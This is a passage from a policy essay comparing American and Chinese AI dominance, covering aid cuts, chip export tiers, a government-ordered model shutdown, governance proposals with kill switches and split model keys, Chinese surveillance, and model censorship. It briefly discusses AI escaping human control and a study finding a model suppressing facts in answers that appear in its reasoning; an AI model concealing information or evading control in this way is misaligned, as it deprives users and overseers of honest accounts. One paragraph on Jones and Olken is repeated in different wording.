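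Growth makes it easier to give away food, medicine and energy, because a richer giver hardly misses them. It doesn't make sharing control any easier, since a dominant state that let other states veto how it used its AI would lose as much freedom of action in a rich world as in a poor one. The argument from growth is therefore much stronger for outsiders' income and health than for their freedom or political voice.

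Voters would also have to notice that foreign aid had become cheap. KFF, an American health research organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans what share of the federal budget goes on foreign aid. The average answer is about a quarter, but the true figure is about 1 per cent.

### What rich democracies have given so far

Rich countries have been able to save lives abroad cheaply for decades, so their record gives some idea of what they do when giving costs little. The best example of generosity is PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV and AIDS that George W. Bush started in 2003. The US government credits it with saving about 26 million lives. Eran Bendavid and colleagues checked part of that claim in *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (2012) by comparing adult deaths in nine countries PEPFAR focused on with those in other African countries. They estimated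 that the programme prevented about 740,000 adult deaths between 2004 and 2008. It has typically cost the United States around 0.03 per cent of its output a year.

The people whose lives PEPFAR saved could not vote for Bush, but churches, doctors and AIDS campaigners in the United States pressed for the programme, and both parties supported it. A democracy can end up helping outsiders in this way because some of its citizens care about them and are free to organise. But the outsiders then depend on those citizens continuing to win arguments that outsiders have no part in.

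People abroad lost much of their American aid in 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January and then dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency. According to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, American aid fell by 56.9 per cent that year. Combined aid from the main donors fell by 23.1 per cent to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly drop on record. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the United States now gives the least of the 34 donors relative to the size of its economy.

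Estimates of the resulting deaths are large and uncertain. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Daniella Cavalcanti, Davide Rasella and colleagues, 2025) related death rates in 133 countries to the American aid each had received. It projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts lasted, with a range from 8.5 million to 19.7 million, including about 4.5 million children under five. *How Many Lives Does US Foreign Aid Save?* (Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur, Center for Global Development, 2025) added up estimates for individual programmes and found that aid saved about 3.3 million lives a year before the cuts. Both figures come from models, and nobody has counted the deaths. The actual toll depends on which programmes survive and whether other donors or local governments replace the money. Congress refused to cancel $400 million for PEPFAR in July 2025,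 so the programme's supporters still had some influence.

Aid will probably not recover soon. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9 per cent in 2026. Health aid is expected to end the year 29 to 46 per cent below its 2024 level, and malaria aid up to 60 per cent below. Malawi relies on foreign sources for about 60 per cent of its health spending and may lose half of its direct health aid. The OECD describes the cuts as policy choices, since total aid would rise slightly in 2026 if donors kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025.

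The long-run trend counts against the cheap-generosity argument more than one bad year does, because the argument depends on a richer country continuing to give at least the same share of its income. In the early 1960s, the main donors gave about half of 1 per cent of their national income. Their income per head has more than tripled since then, but in 2025 they gave 0.26 per cent. They still gave far more money in total than in the 1960s, and the total is what matters to the people receiving it. Democracies also differ widely in how much they give, so outsiders would have good reason to care which one was in the lead. In 2025, Norway gave 1.03 per cent of its income, about ten times the American share.

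Rivalry seems to explain part of the pattern. The United States spent about 1 per cent of its output a year on the Marshall Plan to rebuild Western Europe after 1945, when it feared that communists would take power there. The only earlier time on record when aid fell for three years in a row was 1992 to 1995, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including money from EU institutions, more than the donors gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa. A state with unchallenged AI dominance would have no rival to compete with for other countries' support. The main counterevidence is PEPFAR, which Bush started when the United States had no serious rival.

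Covid-19 vaccines are a harder test, because at first there were too few of them. By the end of 2021, rich countries had vaccinated most of their people, while some poor countries had vaccinated fewer than 2 per cent. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sam Moore, Edward Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates from simulations that sharing the same doses according to need would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. It would have prevented as many as 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept their other precautions for longer while they waited for doses.

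Sharing scarce doses would have made more people in rich countries wait, but paying for more doses would have been a bargain. In *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Ruchir Agarwal and Gita Gopinath of the International Monetary Fund calculated that spending $50 billion to vaccinate the world faster would add $9 trillion to world output by 2025, with about 40 per cent of the gain going to rich countries. Governments were still slow to provide the money. The United States eventually donated nearly 700 million doses, more than any other country, but many arrived after the worst waves of infection had passed. Outsiders did eventually share in the abundance, but if AI progress is fast, the months or years before supplies become plentiful could matter much more than they did with vaccines.

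### Who outside the United States gets chips and models

The US government already decides which foreigners may have advanced AI, and it has changed its policy several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted all countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | almost unlimited |
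| 2 | most of the world, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland | a basic limit of about 50,000 chips per country until the end of 2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other states under arms embargoes | almost none |

Most of the world's people lived in second-tier countries. Poland and Switzerland were in this tier too, so being a democracy did not guarantee a place in the top one. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic chip limit as Portugal, with under 11 million. A single data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Tennessee had more chips than that limit allowed. A second-tier country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and approved companies could apply for more. American cloud companies could also build data centres in these countries, but had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent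 in any one second-tier country.

The rule never took full effect. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Trump announced in May 2025 that he would rescind it. His administration had no general replacement ready and made deals with individual governments instead. In November 2025, it allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. The Emirates had promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those they built at home. Trump also set up a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad.

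The change removed a limit that would have held back most second-tier countries. It also replaced a published rule with bargaining, which favours countries with something to offer. Two of the first countries to benefit were wealthy monarchies. The 2025 deals rewarded investment rather than the support for democracy that Amodei's entente strategy would reward.

Access to the models was even less reliable. In spring 2026, Anthropic offered an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of organisations for defensive use. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reports that the group included Australian security agencies, which got access in late May or early June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access.

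On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards, from every foreigner. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because the government treated letting a foreigner use a model as an export. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

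The government restored access at home first. On 26 June it approved more than 100 American organisations for Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers the same day. *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the US government approved these customers one by one. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the next day the public could use Fable again, in the United States and abroad, but Mythos came back only for American organisations. The Australian agencies were still waiting in early July, although Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, the United States' closest intelligence alliance. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA also lost its access, while two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the early version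 throughout.

After the order was lifted, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to bring the licences back, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to coordinate future releases with the US government and to report malicious use. France's research minister had already complained of a "kill switch" that threatened European science. IO+ also says that Europeans fell behind their American colleagues during the shutdown, but this is doubtful for Fable, because Americans could not use it either.

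The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and the government's security reason may have been sound. The case is still useful because the United States and Australia were on friendly terms. When the American government became nervous about a model, close allies lost access without warning, and Australia's agencies still lacked Mythos after more than 100 American organisations had regained access.

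Open-weight models carry less of this risk. Meta offered its Llama models to the Five Eyes countries for defence work, and then to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions. Kaplan (2025) points out in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that a government can download Llama and run it on its own secure machines. Washington could stop an ally from getting the next version, but it could not easily switch off a copy the ally already had. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the June order with American attempts in the 1990s to stop the export of strong encryption, which failed once the software was freely available everywhere. Frontier models are easier to control because their makers keep them in their own data centres and few others have the hardware to run them.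 The EU has proposed a law to reduce its dependence, but the law would not by itself provide the hardware the EU lacks.

### What would hold a leader to its promises

If outsiders cannot count on the leading state's goodwill, they might ask it to commit itself in advance. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness proposes a settlement with rivals modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with peaceful nuclear technology. The United States would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and its rivals would accept limits on their own AI.

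The offer would come only once the United States was clearly winning, which makes it attractive to Washington and hard for anyone else to trust. A rival sure to lose would take almost any deal, but the United States would no longer need that rival's consent and could stop honouring the deal. The nuclear precedent is mixed. Many countries did get help with reactors, but the recognised nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament, and more than 50 years later they still have about 12,000 warheads. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it 20 years later.

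A simple condition shows where the trouble lies. Let k be what it costs the leader to keep a promise, P the damage that other states could do to it for breaking the promise, and g the value it puts on keeping its word for reasons of its own, such as its voters' conscience. The leader keeps the promise if

k < P + g

Dominance drives P towards zero, while abundance drives k towards zero only for some promises. The numbers in this table are invented percentages of the leader's income.

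| Promise | k | P | g | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed income for outsiders, before dominance | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | yes |
| The same income, after the leader's economy grows 100-fold | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| A veto for outsiders, before dominance | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | yes |
| The same veto, after dominance | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | no |

A dominant state might therefore keep sending money to people abroad long after it had stopped listening to them. The table also holds g constant, but the aid cuts of 2025 suggest that one election can change it.

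*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might share AI's benefits, draws a similar distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power. It suggests making promises credible through ratified treaties, international inspectors, small reversible steps, and valuable assets that a third party holds and a state forfeits if it breaks its promise. It concedes that all of these may fail when a state comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, because that state could defy inspectors and absorb any loss. The mere suspicion of this is enough for other countries to refuse a deal that would have benefited everyone.

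Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by spreading control among several states before anyone has AGI. It argues that if the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project than for one government to do it, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Each member's voting weight would be set roughly by size and then fixed, so that no country could gain power by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

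Forethought gives several reasons for leaving most countries out. The United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the army could be a good thing, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also reasons that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, whereas extending representation to all eight billion multiplies it by far less. That is a fair point about avoiding dictatorship, but the last step decides whether the billions of people left out have any say at all.

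Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which together have about 9 per cent of the world's people. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that did not train frontier models without permission or attack members, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale.

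Votes would be proportional to shares, although companies could not vote. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as what values to build into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With every other founder on its side, the United States would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough. Four of the other founders acting together could block a major decision, and the United States could block one alone.

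Countries that stayed outside would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, a promise that members would not use it against their sovereignty, and part of that 10 per cent. If the project earned $10 trillion a year, their shares would bring in $1 trillion, nearly six times all the aid of 2025. But half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so even India would receive only about 0.9 per cent, too little for a seat on the board, which requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. The coalition would also decide which countries were in good standing. Forethought admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept.

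The model for this is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States could have built the network alone but chose in 1964 to share it. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed some allied votes. It promised to renegotiate later in exchange for a quick agreement on favourable terms, and it did. From 1973 the new terms capped its votes at 40 per cent, and the American company that managed the network began to hand over control.

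Intelsat is good evidence that a leading democracy can give up power on schedule. But the United States had reasons to comply, since it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their soil and wanted to win over poorer countries before the Soviet Union did. In the condition above, P and g were both high in 1973. When the Cold War ended, the United States lost much of its interest in the project, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company. Forethought's draft treaty for AGI also promises a renegotiation, within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the talks could come after the other members had lost their leverage.

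For this reason Forethought relies on physical safeguards as well as promises. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, if technically possible, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. The members would also set rules for the AI itself, so that it was not loyal to any one country.

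These safeguards would make a betrayal harder, but a government whose soldiers controlled the building might still disable the switch or copy the model, which has to be unlocked to run. Rules built into the AI would help only as long as nobody could retrain it in secret. The founders would also hold all the switches and keys, so a Nigerian or an Indonesian would have to trust nine foreign governments instead of one. That is safer if the nine disagree, but it helps little if they agree to neglect everyone else.

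People in other countries would be more secure if they had things the leading state could not take back, such as copies of models, factories on their own soil and the knowledge to run both. However, *Sharing the AI Windfall* counts unmonitored access to the best models as sharing power, and leaves it off its list of benefits the United States might offer. Other countries could bargain for more while American companies still need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and foreign customers, but most poorer countries have little such leverage.

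## Would Chinese dominance be worse than American dominance?

Most Western writers on AI assume that Chinese dominance would be worse. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, finds three fears behind this assumption. China might use AI to overthrow Western governments. Its wealth and prestige might lead other countries to copy its way of governing. Or its rulers might make themselves impossible to overthrow, which would mainly threaten people in China. Panickssery thinks the first fear is the most common and is unfounded.

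The comparison also depends on where a person lives. Americans and Chinese citizens would each belong to the dominant state in one case, but the other 79 per cent of humanity would be foreigners in both. How each state treats foreigners matters most to them.

### Why Amodei ranks the Communist Party first

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the possible holders of powerful AI by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that build frontier AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies such as his own. He considers each one's access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. It has a one-party government and already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western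 region of Xinjiang.

Amodei expects powerful AI to make such surveillance far more thorough. The AI could break into almost any computer, read the messages there and list everyone who disagreed with the government, even people who had never openly said so. Drones could follow every citizen, and AI companions could shape people's opinions over years. He thinks the Chinese people would suffer most, and points out that they have no say in what their government does.

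His ranking combines how likely a government is to get powerful AI with how badly it would use it. China's chance of overtaking the United States makes China more dangerous overall, but doesn't affect which country's dominance would be worse. That depends on the other two reasons, one-party rule and China's record of repression. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's mass detention of Uyghurs may amount to crimes against humanity.

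### How facial recognition affects protest

The best evidence on whether AI helps the Party keep control is about facial recognition, an older kind of AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition, quarter by quarter in each prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

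Police might also buy more wherever they expect trouble, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a natural experiment. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people go out to protest, and police can't control it. When the researchers counted only the unrest that local weather could explain, on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, purchases rose by about 0.35 standard deviations or slightly more.

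They then tested whether the purchases worked, by measuring how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather favoured it.

| Police equipment in the prefecture | Rise in unrest for each standard deviation of more favourable weather |
|---|---|
| Average facial recognition | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more facial recognition | 0.69 |
| Average facial recognition and cameras combined | 0.91 |
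| One standard deviation more of the combination | 0.34 |

Extra facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by more than half when combined with high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software had no such effect. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had none either, which suggests that the police made the difference, not a generally more modern local government.

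The result for facial recognition alone is statistically rather weak. In two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues ran, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The counts of unrest come from news reports, so well-equipped prefectures might have been better at hiding protests, although the pattern was similar for events of different political sensitivity. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

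The police hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the fear that AI will let rulers rely on fewer human enforcers. But nobody has yet measured how newer AI affects protest. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user apparently linked to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had built it.

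### Surveillance for export

Police contracts also made the Chinese companies more competitive. Within two years of winning a contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Many of these were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

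*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements and news reports to compile 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States made 211 with 57. The two differed more in which countries bought from them than in these totals.

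| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States | From other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

Beraja and colleagues found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than expected from its other advanced exports, such as robots. The difference was close to zero for the United States. They used other exports as a baseline because strong democracies are richer and buy more of everything. Weak democracies and autocracies, but not strong democracies, also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest.

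Elections in these countries tended to become less fair in the years when they bought Chinese systems, but their governments may have been planning a crackdown anyway. American companies might also publicise fewer of their sales to dictators, although Beraja and colleagues got similar results in their main comparison when they left out the United States.

Nearly two-thirds of the deals that weak democracies and autocracies made were with countries other than China or the United States. American dominance would therefore do little to stop dictators from acquiring surveillance technology unless the United States also restrained its allies. American law also offers foreigners little protection from American surveillance. American intelligence agencies may collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, and they targeted almost 300,000 people this way in 2024.

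### Censorship and slant in the models

Much of the world could come to learn about politics from a dominant state's models. China requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test their models on a bank of forbidden questions, and a model must refuse to answer at least 95 per cent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second bank of permitted questions, so a company cannot pass with a model that avoids politics altogether.

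*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) compared how Chinese and American models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent of the time and Baidu's 32 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for models from OpenAI and Meta. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate.

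The models still contain some of the missing information. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara gave DeepSeek's model 646 sensitive prompts and read the reasoning it wrote before each answer. Sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. There is little sign so far that this kind of training makes Chinese models better at deception in general, though some people worry that it will.

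American models have a slant too. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge how 24 models, most of them American, answered 30 political questions. Respondents found most of the models left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans noticed the slant. A left-leaning tone on taxes or guns could influence millions of users, but it doesn't hide what their government has done.

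The American government has also started to pressure companies. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that were "ideologically neutral", which leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral. The order covers only government purchases, so American companies may still offer the public whatever models they like, which Chinese companies can't do at home.

Outsiders can get round the censorship in Chinese models as long as China publishes them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided, and published its own version. Users cannot retrain most American frontier models in this way.

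### Whether China would be more careful

Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control could argue for preferring Chinese dominance. The Chinese Communist Party constantly looks for threats to its power, so it might treat such an AI like an invading army and stop it early. *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025), a summary of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the political scientist Victor Shih, says that China is developing "brakes" alongside more capable AI because it fears that somebody could use AI to take power from the Party. *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* doubts that the United States would shut down a popular and profitable project for everyone's good.

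China has shown some willingness to slow companies' replacement of workers with AI. In spring 2026, a court in Hangzhou ruled for a man whose job was to check an AI system's answers. After AI took over his work, his employer offered him another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that replacing a worker with AI was the company's own choice, so it was not a legal reason for dismissal. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached the same conclusion about a worker who collected map data, and the authorities publicised both cases.

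Such rulings make AI less profitable, because a company that must keep paying the worker saves little by replacing him. Most American employers could have dismissed both men without giving a reason. China has also restricted AI that imitates human companions. Before the rules took effect in July, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their customised agents, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026).

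China has also turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States had agreed to sell it. China's plan to build its own chip industry explains the refusal at least as well as a lack of urgency or a fear of AI does, because buying American chips would take customers away from Huawei.

The court rulings also have a simpler explanation. They apply ordinary labour law, and the Party has long worried that unemployed workers will protest. The rulings may give Chinese workers real protection, at least while that worry lasts. The companion rules are better evidence of caution because they forced companies to withdraw products, but they concern users' mental health and have little to do with losing control of AI.

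An engineer in China who saw that a model was dangerous would have to tell the Party privately and hope that it listened. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. In the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant argues that censorship would make the world less likely to hear about early accidents. Another replies that the leading laboratories in both countries publish little.

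American companies have recently shown more caution than their government. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and announced a broader pause in September. That month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026).

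Research on AI safety is stronger in the United States and Britain. The same online discussion includes questions about where China's equivalents of METR are and which prominent Chinese scientists have warned about extreme risks. Some have, including Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, who signed a warning in *Science* in 2024 with Western researchers. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and three Chinese companies a D or D-. Meta and xAI, both American, also got grades in the D range, so knowing which company leads may tell us more than knowing its nationality.

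### Who would share the income with its own people

One participant in that discussion thinks China would divide the wealth from AI more fairly than the United States would, because the Chinese government controls big business, while in the United States wages have grown slowly and the rich have become much richer. Another replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and thinks hardship builds character. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity", but during slumps China has preferred investing in industry to giving households money.

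Pensions show how each country treats people who no longer work. More than 170 million older Chinese, most of them in the countryside, depend on a basic public pension that averages about 240 yuan ($33) a month, or about 3 per cent of China's income per head. The average retired American worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, the national pension scheme, or roughly 27 per cent of American income per head. Chinese people who had formal jobs in towns get much more than the basic pension. Even so, the figures are evidence against expecting a party that calls itself socialist to be generous to people without work.

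### Would a secure regime repress less?

The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that the Party's repression might end once nobody could challenge its power. It argues that Xi sent Uyghurs to camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with superintelligence. Small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would have no reason to worry about what people thought or said.

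Suppose p is the chance that dissent brings down the regime, L is what its rulers would lose if that happened, v is the value they put on obedience for its own sake, and c is what repression costs them. They repress if

pL + v > c

AI dominance would make p very small, as the argument requires. But AI would also make c very small, because software can watch people more cheaply than police officers can. If both fell to zero, the rulers would keep repressing people as long as v was above zero.

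The study of police purchases found that they rose after unrest, which suggests that fear explains much of Chinese surveillance. But the Party also controls behaviour that threatens nobody. In 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week and told broadcasters to stop showing men it considered effeminate. Fear of revolt does not easily explain either rule. Past dictatorships also rarely relaxed just because they had become secure.

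Even if the argument is right, people would gain only some kinds of freedom. A regime that could not fall might let people complain because complaining would change nothing. They would then have more personal freedom than people in China have now, but no say in how they were governed.

### Progress, accidents and war in the long run

Over a very long time, the comparison might depend less on present abuses than on which society is better at noticing its mistakes. Ordinary people might live comfortably under a Chinese-led order, and a planned economy run by advanced AI would probably avoid disasters like China's famine of 1958 to 1961. But rulers who allowed no rival ideas might never discover that they were treating someone badly. Many moral reforms, such as the abolition of slavery, began with small groups whose opinions most people rejected, and an open society is more likely to let such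 groups speak.

Taiwan shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage, but since the late 1980s it has become a democracy with a free press, and in 2019 it was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. This suggests that the obstacle to such freedoms in China is one-party rule rather than Chinese culture.

The argument has weaknesses. Open societies also contain people with cruel ideas, such as the belief that sinners deserve eternal torment. Pluralism may not survive AI in the United States either, if having copies of one system make most decisions becomes the cheapest option. The American habit of debate would help outsiders only if the people debating took outsiders' interests seriously.

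Who leads might also affect the risk of an accident. China is behind, so any lead it took would probably be small and, by Aschenbrenner's reasoning, too short to allow a pause for safety work. An American lead could be long enough, though the US government might choose not to use it for that. But a single Chinese state project would not have to compete with Chinese companies.

The effect on the risk of war is even harder to judge. A country far behind might give up, or it might attack before its position became hopeless. Panickssery also points out that an American lead could tempt Washington to replace the Chinese government. Some Chinese people might welcome that, but they could also die in the resulting war.

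### How each country looks from outside

China has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has invaded several countries since then. This supports Panickssery's view that China is not set on conquest. But the United States has been the strongest military power for decades, while China has always faced a stronger opponent, so China's record doesn't show how it would act if it were dominant. China also claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and its troops fought Indian soldiers in a deadly clash in 2020.

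Both countries use their economic power to punish critics. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. The United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025. China has given foreigners less help than the United States has. Most of its development money has been loans, and it sold far more Covid-19 vaccine doses abroad than it donated.

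China now helps people in other countries most by releasing open-weight models. Chinese companies have good reason to release them while they are behind, because free models attract users who would otherwise pay for better American ones. A Chinese company with the best model would have much more to gain by keeping it private, and the Party would have to decide whether to let foreigners have it.

People in other countries trust neither government very much. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Only 44 per cent of Americans trusted their own country to do it. The survey included India, Nigeria and Indonesia, but many of the 25 countries were rich allies of the United States.

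By contrast, China ranks above America in Gallup's polls, which cover more than 130 countries. In 2025, median approval of China's leadership was 36 per cent, while approval of America's fell from 39 to 31 per cent. Both surveys can be right, because Gallup asked about leadership in general, and people may dislike what Washington is doing and still trust it more than Beijing with AI. Neither survey included a question on whether any state should dominate.

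### Institutions and present governments

The eight-point fall in a single year shows how much America's reputation depends on who is president. A later president could reverse Trump's aid cuts, chip deals and opposition to AI regulation. American courts, elections and newspapers change more slowly, although some of these checks have weakened. In China, censorship and the ban on opposition parties have continued under every leader since 1949, while the scale of the camps in Xinjiang was due to Xi. Xi also removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, which makes it harder for the Party to replace a bad leader.

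AI dominance could be an exception to the rule that institutions usually deserve more weight than the people now in office. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it within a few years, the decisions of one president or general secretary might be permanent, and the next election would come too late to change them. American dominance therefore has the greatest advantage over Chinese dominance if it develops slowly enough for voters to react.

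There is good evidence that Chinese dominance would be worse for freedom and political voice within the dominant country. China's people cannot remove their government, which censors AI by law and uses AI against protest with some success. There is less evidence on income, though the comparison of pensions favours the United States. China's surveillance exports and censored models suggest that its dominance would also be worse for people in other countries, but this evidence is weaker because most of those exports went to governments that chose to buy them. Neither government has ever held the power that AI dominance would bring, so predictions about how a dominant China would treat foreigners, whether it would repress less once it was secure, and which country would stop a dangerous AI in time are mostly guesses about motives.

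## Is concentrated power harmful whoever holds it?

Some people would reject American and Chinese dominance alike, because they think nobody should have that much power. Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions for everyone else and nobody can stop or replace them. Concentrated power might be harmful because too much depends on one ruler, mistakes go uncorrected, power makes its holder worse, or nobody should have to live at another person's mercy, even if that person is kind.

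Most of the evidence is about rulers' power within their own countries, while AI dominance would give one state power over others. A dominant democracy might still share power among its own citizens, but people in other countries would face a government they could not stop or replace, whether it was in Washington or Beijing.

### How much depends on one ruler

Rulers' effects on an economy are hard to measure because a bad economy is often the reason they lose power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is more or less random with respect to the economy.

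"Do Leaders Matter?", a 2005 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compared economic growth in the five years before and after national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. The variance of changes in growth was 31 per cent larger around these deaths than at other times, which suggests that leaders affect growth. The deaths of autocrats accounted for this, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was much stronger where there was no legislature, and it disappeared where there were political parties. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year after his death.

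Jones and Olken estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. If income grows 2 per cent a year under an average autocrat, it rises by about half over 20 years. It more than doubles under an autocrat one standard deviation better, and falls slightly under one who is equally far below average.

This makes autocracy a gamble, but not necessarily a bad one. Across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was almost zero. In the example, a country with an equal chance of getting the good or the bad ruler would even end up slightly richer on average than one with the average ruler, because growth compounds. The gamble counts against concentrated power only if the losses hurt more than the gains help, as in a famine, or if bad rulers are more common than good ones.

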